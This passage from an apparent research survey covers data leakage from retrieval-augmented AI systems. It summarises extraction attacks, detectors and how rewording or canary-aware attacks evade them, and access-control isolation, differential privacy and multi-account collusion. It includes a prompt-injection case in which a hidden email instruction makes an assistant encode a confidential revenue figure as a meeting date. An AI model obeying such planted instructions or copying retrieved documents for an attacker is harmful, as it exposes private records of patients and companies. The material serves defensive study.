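Models that scored higher on a standard test of instruction following also tended to have higher trigger rates. The correlation was 0.58, so the test scores account for about a third of the variation in trigger rates between models. This fits the 2024 finding that instruction tuning makes models much better at copying their documents.

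Zhang and colleagues then tested three common additions to a RAG system. A reranker, which reorders the fetched chunks by relevance, made no significant difference. A rewriter, which turns each question into several variants to search more widely, helped weak attacks reach more documents, but its effect varied. On the medical documents, it raised coverage from about 52% to 69%, while average leakage across six models rose only from 10.6% to 11.4%. On a set of scientific abstracts, coverage fell slightly.

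The third addition, a summariser, extracts the relevant parts of each chunk for the answering model. With Gemma 3 27B on financial documents, it cut leakage from 39.2% to 8.5%, but it also cut faithfulness, a score for how closely the answers follow the retrieved text, from 89.6 to 78.5. On the scientific documents, leakage fell from 20.2% to 0.9% and faithfulness from 86.4 to 41.4. On the medical documents, two of the six models leaked slightly more with the summariser than without it.

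Across the set-ups, systems that gave more faithful answers generally leaked more. This is awkward for a clinic, which wants its assistant to keep closely to the notes.

### Detectors for queries and answers

LeakDojo also includes a query detector, which looks for signs of an extraction attempt and removes the suspicious part of the query. On the financial documents with DeepSeek-V3, the six attacks leaked between 7.3% and 57.5% without the detector and at most 2.0% with it. The detector stopped IKEA too, but Zhang and colleagues had added an explicit copying request to IKEA's questions so they could compare it with the other attacks. Their IKEA figures are therefore weak evidence about the natural-sounding version in the benchmark.

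The query detector was much less effective when the requests were worded differently. Zhang and colleagues wrote two new requests, and the attacks leaked between 11.3% and 59.6% with the detector still running. They then added a second detector, which blocks any answer that shares too much wording with the retrieved chunks. Leakage fell to between 3.2% and 30.0%, still above the 2.0% measured with the query detector alone against the familiar requests.

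General-purpose safety filters did worse. Llama Guard 3, an open model that screens prompts and answers for unsafe content, barely affected the two strongest attacks in the same test. One went from 57.5% to 56.8% and the other stayed at 48.7%. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) put the same filter in front of five systems with 1,000 documents each and ran a new attack with 1,000 or 2,000 queries per system. The filter blocked 1.2% to 40.8% of the queries, yet the attack recovered 50.7% to 96.3% of the documents. Even where the filter blocked the most, recovery fell only from 68.5% to 50.7%. Such filters are probably not trained to treat a request to repeat documents as unsafe.

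Detectors that compare wording can also miss answers that reveal facts without copying the text. Coşğun and colleagues ran another attack, RAGCrawler, which asks natural questions and collects facts from the answers. With useful queries it reached between 38.4% and 84.1% of the documents, but it scored at most 1.0% on the usual test for copied wording. An output detector based on that test would probably have let nearly all of those answers through.

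### Separating topics inside one index

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RAGFort*, try to make a shared datastore harder to explore. Their software first groups similar chunks into topics. It then trains a new embedding model to keep each topic together and push the others away, by minimising the following loss for each chunk *i*:

L(*i*) = −(1/|P(*i*)|) Σ over *p* in P(*i*) of log [ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₚ)/T) / Σ over *a* ≠ *i* of exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₐ)/T) ]

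Here *z* is a chunk's embedding, P(*i*) is the set of other chunks in the training batch on the same topic as chunk *i*, *a* runs over all other chunks in the batch, and T is a constant. The loss is small when a chunk is much more similar to chunks on its own topic than to the rest of the batch. Once the index is rebuilt with these embeddings, a query about diabetes is less likely to retrieve a note on hay fever, so an attacker will find it harder to move from one topic to the next.

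The other part of RAGFort addresses copying within a topic. One model drafts the answer, and a second model replaces parts of the draft where the first model's uncertainty, or its risk of reproducing sensitive text, is too high.

Li and colleagues tested RAGFort on medical dialogues, Enron emails and mathematics problems with three language models, using DGEA and RAG-Thief as the attacks. With RAGFort, the attacks recovered on average 0.51 times as many chunks as without protection, compared with 0.91 for reranking with a similarity limit and 0.87 for summarising. Both parts of RAGFort contribute, since the new index alone gave 0.75 and the two-model check alone gave 0.83. But the remaining leak can still be large. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, RAG-Thief recovered 57% of the medical chunks without RAGFort and 28% with it.

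Most answers stayed about as accurate as before. The largest loss was 2.5 percentage points, on the mathematics problems. Li and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. RAGFort does not identify attackers or raise alarms, so someone slowly copying the datastore can continue.

RAGFort's index groups chunks by subject regardless of who owns them, so its topics don't separate one owner's data from another's. Adler's and Brandt's notes on metformin would belong to the same topic, and the training might even move them closer together. An attacker who had asked about diabetes would find it harder to reach Costa's hay fever prescription, but Adler's question would still fetch Brandt's note.

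### Catching copies as the model writes them

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CanaryRAG, which inserts random strings of characters, called canaries, into the retrieved chunks before they enter the prompt. A normal answer doesn't need these strings, so if one appears in the model's output, the model is probably copying a chunk. The software then stops the answer before that part reaches the user.

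At the same time, a second check gives a small language model the user's query, one of the marked chunks and an instruction to reproduce the chunk. This time the canaries should appear in the output. If they don't, the query is probably interfering with them, and the software treats that as an attack too.

Xie and colleagues compared CanaryRAG with reranking, summarising and RAGFort on three assistants with 500 chunks each. They gave the attacker up to 1,500 attempts and a head start in the form of questions on the right topics. The table lists the percentage of chunks that the attack of Di Maio and colleagues recovered:

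| Datastore | No defence | Reranking | Summarising | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical dialogues | 97.4 | 95.0 | 76.0 | 50.2 | 1.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 78.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 | 42.4 | 5.4 |
| Biomedical texts | 71.0 | 70.6 | 43.0 | 53.8 | 0.4 |

Against RAG-Thief, CanaryRAG let through between 0.2% and 8.8%. All these figures are for an attacker who can continue after being caught, so an operator who suspends suspicious accounts should lose less data.

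The second check matters most when the attacker knows about the defence. CanaryRAG detected 99.2% of ordinary attacks with both checks and 98.2% without the second. Xie and colleagues then designed two attacks against canaries. CanaryRAG detected 94.1% and 95.6% of these, respectively, with both checks, and 51.8% and 23.4% without the second.

The defence interrupted between 0.08% and 0.15% of harmless queries and hardly changed answer quality or waiting times. The extra model raised total computation to 1.9 times that of an unprotected system, compared with 3.25 times for RAGFort and 4.8 times for summarising.

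An operator can also wait for several alarms before suspending an account. If each harmless query has a probability *p* of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least *k* false alarms in *W* queries is

Σ from *i* = *k* to *W* of C(*W*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)^(*W* − *i*)

where C(*W*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* queries out of *W*. With *p* = 0.15%, a patient who asks 100 questions has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of three or more false alarms. The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, which may be optimistic. A patient whose usual way of asking sets off the detector once will probably set it off again.

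CanaryRAG has low recovery rates, but it is meant only to prevent the large-scale reconstruction of a datastore. Xie and colleagues explicitly do not promise to protect any single fact or record. They also leave attacks like IKEA out of their tests, on the grounds that paraphrases make a poor copy of the original. In a clinic's datastore, however, even one paraphrased record could reveal a patient's private information.

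### When there is no bad intent to recognise

Adler's question about metformin was honest and didn't ask for copied text, so a query detector should let it through. Brandt's note also passes the similarity threshold. If the model mentions Brandt's kidneys in its own words, the answer contains no canary and shares little wording with the note. Even detectors that catch every attack fail here, because Adler's question isn't an attack.

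The remaining defence is to rely on the model to keep other patients' details private. An instruction to do so may well prevent this particular leak and is easy to add. But He and colleagues got past such an instruction on every model they tested, and in LeakDojo the same model could withstand one attack and fail against another, so a clinic can't promise its patients much privacy on that basis.

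Detectors do help with one problem that access rules leave open. A thief with the clinic auditor's password could copy every patient's notes despite the compartments, but a detector that flags bulk copying of chunks might stop the theft.

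## What isolation guarantees on paper, and under which assumptions

A detector has to judge whether a question or an answer looks suspicious. An authorisation rule needs no such judgement, because it depends only on who is asking and which document the software is about to return. Arceo and Narsing write the rule as a set. When a user *u* asks a question *q*, the system may return only the documents

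{ *d* in D : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit }

D is the datastore, θ is a minimum relevance, and P is the policy, which gives "permit" or "deny" for every user-document pair.

### Why no question gets around the rule

Suppose the policy denies Adler access to Brandt's note about metformin, and Adler tries to extract it anyway.

1. Adler sends a question. Brandt's note may be the most relevant chunk in the datastore, but it fails the second condition, so it is not in the set. The wording of the question cannot change this, because P depends on the user and the document and *q* does not appear in it.
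2. The software builds the prompt from the operator's instructions, Adler's question and the chunks in the set. The prompt therefore doesn't contain Brandt's note.
3. The model computes its answer from the prompt, its trained parameters and some random choices. If nobody trained it on the note, none of these contains the note's text.
4. Adler uses the answer to write a better question. But the answer owes nothing to the note, so neither does the new question, and the same steps apply again, however many questions Adler asks.

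The attacks in the earlier sections depend on finding a request that makes the model copy its prompt. Such a request may still work perfectly under this rule, but the file Adler gets is Adler's own.

In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this kind for an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 users. The gate reads the user's role, the user's assigned patients and the document's labels, but never the question. Across all 2,520 user-document pairs, it permitted 259 and denied 2,261, exactly as the written policy required. A fixed rule should produce this match, so the result mainly confirms that the software implemented the policy correctly. It also means that any wrong decision in their later experiments came from a wrong label.

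The guarantee covers documents, not facts, so if Adler's own file mentions that a cousin called Brandt had to stop taking metformin, the model can repeat it. Arceo and Narsing also exclude anything the model learned in training. This matters when an organisation fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on its own files, because a model that several tenants share could then reveal one tenant's documents to another without retrieving anything. *Position*, by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), proposes a matching rule for that case, under which a user may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data.

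A less obvious gap appears when the software ranks documents before it checks permissions. Thornton and colleagues point out that the ranking can itself reveal information the user has no right to. In the clinic example, filtering after the search left out the line about Adler's normal kidney values, which ranked fourth. With three chunks per question the line is still missing, but without Brandt's note in the datastore it would rank third and appear in the answer. Adler never sees any of Brandt's note, but the missing line hints that another patient's file closely matches the question. This is a weak form of membership inference. A database that applies the filter during the search avoids it, because forbidden chunks then take up no places in the ranking.

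### What has to be true

Arceo and Narsing state the assumptions behind their guarantee. The login system must match each user to the right tenant, the ownership labels must be correct and fixed from the time a document enters the system, the database must apply the filter, and all of this must happen before the software builds the prompt. If any of these assumptions fails, the guarantee can break, but the damage depends on which one fails.

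If the login system mistakes Adler for Brandt, the filter works correctly but gives Adler Brandt's file. That mistake exposes one compartment, but a more serious one can happen inside the system. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its own broad rights on behalf of a user who lacks them. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent queries the personnel database under its own account. The software has then checked P(agent, *d*) instead of P(*u*, *d*), so every user in effect has the agent's access. Thornton and colleagues prevent this by giving the assistant no rights of its own.

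A single wrong label exposes one document to the wrong people, but a system that labels badly will repeat the error across the datastore. Thornton and colleagues had six language models, one of them in two settings, read each of the 105 documents once and label how sensitive it was and which roles could see it. Using these labels, the gate released between 9 and 64 of the 2,261 pairs that the original policy denied, and refused between 26 and 100 of the 259 that the policy permitted.

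The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents but matched the list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%, and every wrongful release came from an error in that list. Running the same labelling request five times changed between 13 and 124 access decisions, depending on the model. Thornton and colleagues argue that better models won't solve this, because models can't tell from a medical note who in a particular clinic should read it. That seems right for an organization's own rules, but a single annotator wrote the reference labels, so the results can't separate a model's mistakes from reasonable disagreement. This doesn't affect the repeated runs, which compare each model only with itself.

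Permissions also change over time. Bhatt and colleagues list incorrect access lists, new users and users who lose their access as problems that still need work. If Brandt changes doctors and nobody updates the list, the old doctor's questions can still retrieve Brandt's notes, and each retrieval will be permitted under the rule.

If the database doesn't apply the filter, the system becomes a shared datastore again, open to all the same attacks. Arceo and Narsing's software therefore checks the results a second time, even when the database is supposed to have filtered them. The check also has to run on a machine that the attacker doesn't control. If it runs in an app on Adler's laptop, Adler can modify the app to skip it. Arceo and Narsing recommend keeping the whole loop of searching, calling tools and querying the model on the server, where users decide what to ask but not how the search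 runs.

The last assumption is that the access check finishes before anything else uses the retrieved text. A check that runs after the search still keeps forbidden text from the model if it finishes before the software builds the prompt, but it comes too late if a summariser has already read the chunks or the software has logged them. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a finding by Namboothiri that fetching first and checking afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries.

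Some systems need to check access more than once. Graph-based retrieval starts from one document and follows links to related ones. Adler's note might link to a page on metformin, and that page to Brandt's note. Checking only the starting document would miss Brandt's note. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that repeats the check at every link. Long conversations raise a similar problem, since a document added earlier may still be in the prompt after the user has lost access to it.

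Arceo and Narsing's guarantee assumes no insider attacks, no hijacked servers, and no leaks through response times or caches. Later experiments recover data by attacking some of these assumptions.

### What the rule leaves within reach

Arceo and Narsing's test system has 300 documents, 100 each for three tenants: finance, engineering and legal. In a shared datastore, one account can reach all 300. Under the isolation rule, a finance account can reach at most the 100 that belong to finance, so a thief with one account could take two-thirds less. With *N* documents split equally among *m* tenants, each account can reach *N*/*m*, so the benefit grows with the number of tenants. In a clinic with 10,000 chunks split equally among 5,000 patients, each patient's login can reach two chunks.

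The split is rarely equal in practice. If finance owned 280 of the 300 documents and the other two tenants owned ten each, the average compartment would still hold 100, but a stolen finance login would give access to 280.

The rule does not protect the 100 documents from the finance account or whoever controls it. *Protection Is Not One Event* stresses that zero unauthorised retrieval does not measure what happens when the user is authorised. Isolation also reduces the number of questions needed to copy everything an account can reach. At five chunks per question and one chunk per document, an attacker needs at least 60 questions to fetch 300 documents but only 20 to fetch 100. Separating finance from engineering does not stop a departing employee with finance access from copying the finance files. A company worried about that has to rely on detectors, query limits or narrower permissions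 within finance.

### Answers with more than one reader

The rule accounts for only one user, but many answers go to other people. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose email assistant searches her mailbox to draft replies. Bob, who can only send her emails, hides an instruction in one of them. When Alice asks for a reply to Bob, the assistant retrieves a confidential revenue figure of $7 million and encodes it by suggesting a meeting on 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends the message.

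Arceo and Narsing's rule doesn't stop this, because Alice made the request and may read the revenue figure. Bhatt and colleagues therefore require that every recipient be allowed to see every source. If *U* is the set of everyone involved, a document can enter the prompt only if

P(*u*, *d*) = permit for every *u* in *U*

Bob isn't allowed to read the revenue document, so the assistant can't use it in a reply to him, whatever his email contains. If Alice copies Charlie on the reply, he must also be allowed to read any document the assistant uses.

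When a document fails the test, the software leaves it out or, if Alice reviews each draft, asks for her explicit consent. The request would have to name the revenue document. Her approval of the finished text is not enough, since she had already approved the harmless-looking date.

The drawback is that the assistant can use only documents that all readers are allowed to see. In the 300-document example, a finance employee writing to an engineer would get a draft that uses no internal documents, because their compartments don't overlap, but the rule would barely restrict a letter from Brandt's doctor to Brandt. The rule also can't stop a permitted recipient from forwarding the message to others.

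Siu and colleagues generalise this idea by defining data isolation in terms of permitted flows. They draw a graph whose points are users, files, tools and other parties, with an arrow wherever information may pass from one to another. When an agent sends a piece of information *x* to some destinations, the system preserves isolation if

(*s*, *s*′) is in R for every source *s* of *x* and every destination *s*′

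where R is the set of permitted arrows. In their example, a cooking assistant learns User A's grocery budget in one session and mentions it to User B in another. No search of A's files needs to take place during B's session, so a rule about retrieval alone could miss the leak. The definition also covers the malicious booking tool from the first section. Brandt may read Brandt's own health details, but there is no arrow from those details to the tool.

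This definition is more complete than the authorisation rule but much harder to enforce. The software would have to track which sources influenced each piece of output, and Siu and colleagues regard tracking information through a neural network as an unsolved problem. A conservative alternative is to treat everything in the prompt as having influenced everything in the answer. For retrieved documents, this results in the same rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose. Siu and colleagues found few defences that address data isolation, and note that most benchmarks clear the agent's memory between tasks, so they can't detect leaks like the one between A and B.

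### How differential privacy differs

Isolation settles who may read a document. Differential privacy limits how much any one document can change the output, no matter who reads it. Arzanipour and colleagues give the standard definition. Take two datastores *D* and *D*′ that differ in a single item, which in *Private-RAG* (2025) is exactly one document. A randomised system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

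Pr[M(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(*D*′) in *S*] + δ

With small ε and δ, the answers look much the same whether or not Brandt's note is in the datastore, so an attacker learns little about the note.

Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, uses the definition to show what this means for copying. Let *S* be all outputs that display Brandt's note word for word, and let *D*′ be the datastore without the note. Assuming the note is identifiable, the system can't display it from *D*′, so that probability is zero. The inequality then becomes

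Pr[the system displays the note] ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ = δ

A document can therefore appear verbatim with probability at most δ, whatever ε is. This limit applies to every reader, including both Brandt and Brandt's doctor.

In the same terms, isolation fully protects Brandt's note from Adler, with ε and δ both zero, provided the filter runs before the ranking and the other assumptions hold, but it doesn't protect the note from Brandt's doctor. Differential privacy partially protects it from both. A patient who wants to read a test result needs isolation, while a researcher asking how many patients stopped taking metformin needs an answer that draws on many files without revealing any one of them.

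Differential privacy in RAG often protects less than it sounds. Zhang compares five differentially private RAG systems and finds that three of them work mainly at ε = 10, which allows an output to be about 22,000 times as likely with a document as without it. These systems also protect single documents, but a patient may have many. The general conversion from documents to people multiplies ε by the number of records, so ε = 10 per document becomes ε = 200 for someone with 20 records. Bhatt and colleagues raise the same objection about fine-tuning, where the data to protect may be a whole department's related files.

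The losses also add up over questions. If each answer has its own limit of 10, the simplest bound for 100 answers is 1,000. *Private-RAG* instead sets one total budget for a series of questions. In Zhang's account, it gives each document an allowance and stops using the document once the allowance runs out. In the setting of the main experiments, a document can count towards only one answer. If each question has a 1% chance of using up a given document, there is an even chance that the document will be used up after about 70 questions. If the chance per question is 25%, that point comes after fewer than three. This setting would work poorly for a doctor who asks many questions about the same patient, because the system could soon stop using that patient's documents.

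The privacy guarantee also depends on where the system adds randomness. Arzanipour and colleagues propose adding noise to the relevance scores and argue that the model then can't leak more than the retriever does. This would follow if the model saw only the noisy result, because later processing can't undo differential privacy, but the model also reads the full text of the documents the retriever selects. *ScoreShield* (2026) explains that private scores are often sufficient when the system releases only scores, rankings or document names. Protecting the generated answer generally requires a further step, such as randomising the generation or replacing the documents with a private version beforehand.

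### One attacker with several accounts

Differential privacy measures privacy loss per unit, and a service with many customers might naturally choose the account as that unit. Burnat (2026) argues in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* that this can be the wrong unit, because one person can hold several accounts and pool the answers.

Burnat analyses a service that adds random noise to the similarity scores before it picks the best documents, with enough noise to keep each account within a limit of ε. An attacker who repeats a question can average out some of the noise. With *k* accounts, the attacker gets *k* times as many noisy measurements, and the typical error of their average shrinks by a factor of √*k*. The combined loss therefore grows as

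ε(joint) ≈ √*k* · ε(account)

If each account has a loss limit of 1, ten colluding accounts can together reach about 3.16 and fifty about 7.07, without any exceeding its own limit. The permitted ratio between the two probabilities rises from about 2.7 (e¹) for one account to about 24 for ten and nearly 1,200 for fifty. These figures use only the main term of Burnat's bound, so the full bound is somewhat higher. To keep the joint loss within a fixed limit, a provider has to choose a maximum number of colluding accounts and divide each account's limit by the square root of that number. Burnat's method for detecting colluding accounts looks for similar questions, so attackers can evade it by varying theirs.

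The risk in practice may be much smaller than the bound. Burnat ran a membership inference attack and measured how often it ranked a document in the datastore above one that wasn't, where guessing would score 50%. In a small store with 50 background documents and a loose limit of 16 per account, the rate rose from about 60% with one account to 81% with twenty. With a million passages, the rate rose from 50% to about 54% for an attacker who saw only the returned documents. Both tests covered only retrieval, not what the model's answer might reveal.

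The analysis applies to accounts that search the same index, such as those of several employees of one company. An attacker using accounts from other tenants learns nothing about that index as long as access control works. In the 300-document example, an attacker with ten finance accounts can still reach only the 100 finance documents, but an attacker with one account in each tenant can reach all 300.

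## Controlled tests of isolated datastores

In theory, the isolation rule keeps other tenants' documents out of the prompt whatever the user asks. Arceo and Narsing tested whether it does so in working software. Their system held 300 synthetic documents across three tenants, with overlapping topics so that a finance user's question could easily match an engineering document. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini generated the answers.

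### Four versions of one system

The researchers ran the system in four configurations. The search either applied the authorisation filter or ranked all 300 documents by relevance alone. The control loop, which determines when to search and passes the results to the model, ran either in the user's application (the client) or on the server.

Each configuration received 300 ordinary questions from users about their own tenant's documents, 300 cross-tenant probes (such as a finance user asking for engineering documents), and 90 probes with prompt injections. A probe counted as a leak if it returned at least one unauthorised chunk. The cross-tenant leakage rate is the share of cross-tenant probes that leaked.

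| Control loop | Filter | Cross-tenant leakage rate | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Off | 98–100% | 72 of 90 |
| Client | On | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Server | Off | 98–100% | 56 of 90 |
| Server | On | 0% | 0 of 90 |

Without the filter, the injections leaked less often than plain questions did, probably because the extra text made them a worse match for the documents. Arceo and Narsing attribute these leaks to ordinary relevance ranking, not to the injected instructions. With the filter on, the search prevented the leaks, so the zero result doesn't show that GPT-4o mini resisted the injections.

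The leakage rate measures what the search returned, which a user would not necessarily have seen. In the attacks on shared datastores, some models left much of the retrieved text out of their answers. The 98–100% is therefore best read as the share of probes in which the search returned another tenant's document, and the user would be kept from seeing its contents only if the model left them out of its answer.

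*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports a much larger test, using the stored memories of AI agents. Its two filtered designs, which check permissions before ranking, assembled 200,000 contexts (the retrieved material that goes to the model), and none contained a forbidden item. Unrestricted search put forbidden items into 82,266 of 100,000 contexts (82%), with an average of 2.7 per affected context.

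The study also checked the access-control code by planting 71 faults in it, and its tests caught them all. Planting faults is useful because a filter that works on 200,000 normal requests can still have a fault in code that none of those requests used. However, the faults were planted in an earlier revision of the software than the one used in the main experiment. The later revision passed a smaller set of 30 checks.

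### Where the filter runs

In Arceo and Narsing's table, the filter works equally well with client-side and server-side control, but every client-side probe went through an application that called the filtered search as intended. If a user modified the application to skip the filter, leakage would return to the level in the table's first row.

A server-side filter can run in the application's code or in the database engine. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared the two using 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. Both versions ran on PostgreSQL, a relational database, with the pgvector extension for searching embeddings.

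In the split version, the database searched one table for similar embeddings and then looked up details such as the owner in another. Application code merged the results. In the unified version, a single database query searched for similar documents that belonged to the right tenant. The split version leaked on two of 1,000 queries (0.2%), and the unified version leaked on none.

Budigi and Sirigiri describe the cause only as a bug in the application's filter, which they simulated. They mention that a programmer can forget the filter in some part of the code, or that the filter can fail through a race condition, a fault that depends on the exact timing of two operations. The split version updated a document's details and its embedding separately, with an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds. If a clinic moves a misfiled note from Adler's file to Brandt's, a filter that reads the old entry during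 such a gap could still release the note to Adler.

The researchers simulated the bug, so the 0.2% is not an estimate of how often real applications leak. The experiment does illustrate why fewer steps are safer, since a single query has no separate merging step that could go wrong. But in the study's sample query, a programmer still has to write the condition that names the tenant, and without it the query returns documents from all 20 tenants.

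Row-level security removes this risk by attaching the rule to the table, so the database applies it even if the query doesn't mention tenants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that PostgreSQL's row-level security works unchanged with pgvector. A clinic that keeps its notes in PostgreSQL could therefore use the same rule for ordinary records and embeddings.

### The cost in time

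Arceo and Narsing's filter added about 19 milliseconds to each search: about 14 to contact the login server, 5 to find the tenant's store, and less than one to evaluate the policy. The model took 3 to 7 seconds to answer through OpenAI's service, so the filter's delay was less than 1% of the model's time. When the researchers ran a small model on their own hardware, it took about 450 milliseconds to answer, and the filter's delay was about 4% of that.

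In the full timings, the filtered configurations were faster on average, taking 3.9 seconds rather than 4.2 with client-side control and 6.9 rather than 7.6 with server-side control. The filter is unlikely to have saved that much time, and Arceo and Narsing attribute the differences to variation in OpenAI's response times.

Server-side control was much slower, adding about 3 seconds per answer, and it roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under heavy load. Part of the delay comes from waiting for the complete answer before showing any of it, so users would notice the delay less if the text appeared as the model wrote it. An organisation that trusts all its tenants might reasonably keep control on the client, as Arceo and Narsing suggest, but a clinic can't assume that every patient with a login is trustworthy.

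Filtering inside the database can make searches faster. In Budigi and Sirigiri's unified version, an unfiltered similarity search took a median of 0.91 milliseconds, and one limited to a single tenant and category took 0.46 milliseconds. The split version took 1.77 milliseconds for the same restricted search.

### The cost in missing results

A filter that runs after the search can reduce answer quality far more than speed. Arceo and Narsing measured the loss in quality with recall at five, the share of the correct chunks that appear among the five results. Their software fetched five times as many chunks as it needed and then removed those the user was not allowed to see.

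| Chunks in the store | Recall at five | Time for a filtered search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 3.8 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 3.9 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 5.2 ms |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 11.4 ms |

Each tenfold increase in the store's size cut recall to a tenth. At 50,000 chunks, the search was still fast and leaked nothing, but it found almost none of the right documents. An operator who monitored only leaks and response times would miss the problem. Arceo and Narsing report that databases that filter during the search keep recall at 1.000 at all these sizes.

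In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, filtering after the search caused no loss. The search could look through 20 items, and each test history had only eight distracting ones, so enough permitted results always remained. The two findings are compatible because the loss depends on whether the search fetches enough permitted chunks.

Das, Devadkar and Godbole (2026), in *Recall-Bounded Staleness for Filtered Multi-Tenant ANN Graph Indexes under Concurrent Updates*, derive how many chunks are enough. Suppose a user wants *k* results, the search fetches *L* candidates, and the user may read a share σ of the chunks close to the question. On average, *L*σ candidates survive the filter, so

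expected recall ≤ min(1, *L*σ / *k*)

The number that survives varies from question to question, so the search needs some margin above *k*/σ. Das and colleagues put the length needed for about 95% recall at

*L* ≈ 1.25 *k* / σ

For ten results and a user who is allowed to read 1% of the nearby chunks, this comes to 1,250 candidates, or 12,500 if the share is 0.1%.

The relevant share is the user's share of the chunks near the question, which can differ greatly from their share of the whole store. If hundreds of the clinic's patients take metformin, most of the chunks closest to Adler's question come from other people's diabetes notes, and very few are Adler's. If Adler asks about a rare condition that no other patient has, the closest chunks might be mostly Adler's, and a much shorter list would be enough.

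Das and colleagues show that forecasting recall from a tenant's average share gives too optimistic a result, so an operator can't safely plan with it. Recall can't exceed 100%, so questions with many permitted chunks nearby can't make up for questions with almost none.

Checking permissions before ranking avoids the problem and can improve on a system with no access control. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, it raised recall at five by 0.298 compared with unrestricted search, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. Recall was also 0.233 higher than in a design that confined each session to its own data. That design leaked nothing either, but it withheld material from other sessions that the user was entitled to see. A clinic that opened a new compartment for every visit would likewise withhold the records of an earlier visit when Adler asked about it.

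Separate indexes avoid the recall problem too. In a small test by Arceo and Narsing, a filtered shared index and an index per tenant both ranked the right document first every time. The main drawback of separate indexes is the extra copies of shared documents. In *HONEYBEE*'s experiments, one index per role took 27 times the storage of a single shared index. Dividing the data further, by user or by combination of roles, took over 50 times more storage again and sped up searches by less than a factor of two.

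Those figures don't apply well to the clinic's patients, because Adler's and Brandt's files have no notes in common and separate indexes would duplicate nothing. The staff are more like the users in *HONEYBEE*, since a doctor, a nurse and an auditor may all read the same note. Han and colleagues recommend using both methods, with partitions for queries that may access only a small part of the data and a filtered shared index for broad ones. In the clinic, patients would search their own partitions, and the auditor would search the shared index.

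### Separate databases with separate passwords

In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of three departments (human resources, finance, and research and development) its own running copy of the language model and its own vector database with a separate password. The system also deletes a session's documents and conversation when the session ends, which gives the design its name.

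The researchers tried to get into the databases with guessed or leaked passwords, and two of 35 attempts succeeded. They also examined 20 entries in a logging system that the departments shared, and two exposed information across departments.

Both tests are about infrastructure. The study reports that no attack prompt extracted another department's data, but it doesn't give the number of attempts, and its appendix leaves out prompt attacks because isolation makes them difficult. The 2 in 35 figure is therefore not comparable with Arceo and Narsing's leakage rates. It depends on how weak the passwords were and provides little evidence about the risk from a user who can only type questions.

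Separate databases still limit the damage from a stolen password, because each password opens only one department's data. The log entries show that text can leave a compartment without anyone searching it. If the clinic's software writes each prompt to a common log, Brandt's note is copied there as soon as Brandt asks about it, and an authorisation filter on the datastore does not protect that copy.

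Deletion after each session is meant to leave fewer such copies, but it sometimes failed. When the researchers interrupted the program on the user's device, files remained in 3 of 30 runs. Remote deletion failed in 4 of 30 tests because of network errors, a server crash or a locked file.

### Encrypting each user's documents

Encryption can enforce the same boundaries. Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Privacy-Aware RAG*, propose encrypting every chunk and its embedding with the user's own key. After Adler logs in, the server decrypts Adler's chunks and searches them together with any public documents. One version encrypts each chunk separately, and the other links the chunks in a chain where each contains the key to the next. They prove both versions secure under standard cryptographic assumptions but report no experiments.

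The same researchers tested the design in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). They took 100 records from each of four datasets, made 90 of each 100 public and encrypted the other ten. Ten different attacks recovered no private data from any dataset.

The result is weaker than it looks, because any access check that kept the private records out of the search would have stopped eight of the ten attacks equally well. Those eight worked through queries, and in this design an attacker who fails the login can search only the public records. Encryption mattered only against the other two attacks, which tried to reconstruct text from stored embeddings and had access only to encrypted data.

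The security proof assumes that protected hardware on the server keeps the keys secret while the system is running. *PRAG* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the operator doesn't trust the cloud host, and proposes searching the data while it remains encrypted. This hides the documents from the host, but the system still needs a rule for which user may receive which document.

Uploading takes most of the time. For ten chunks of 512 characters, the whole process took about 2.3 seconds with separate encryption and 6.4 seconds with the chain. Decryption took less than 0.006 seconds in both cases. But the server has to decrypt a user's entire private collection before it can search, so a doctor with access to thousands of files would wait longer than Adler. The tests stopped at ten chunks, so they didn't measure how much longer.

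### How much the zeros prove

Most of these tests end in a zero, and the number of attempts limits what each zero can rule out. If a system leaks on a fraction *p* of queries, and the queries are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a clean result makes higher leakage rates unlikely:

| Test | Attempts without a leak | Leakage rates it makes unlikely |
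|---|---|---|
| Arceo and Narsing, injection probes | 90 | above 3.3% |
| Arceo and Narsing, cross-tenant probes | 300 | above 1% |
| Budigi and Sirigiri, unified version | 1,000 | above 0.3% |
| *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* | 200,000 | above 0.0015% |

The first two rows report counts for one filtered configuration. Budigi and Sirigiri's clean run can't rule out the 0.2% rate they measured for the split version, so their case depends more on the design of the unified query than on the count.

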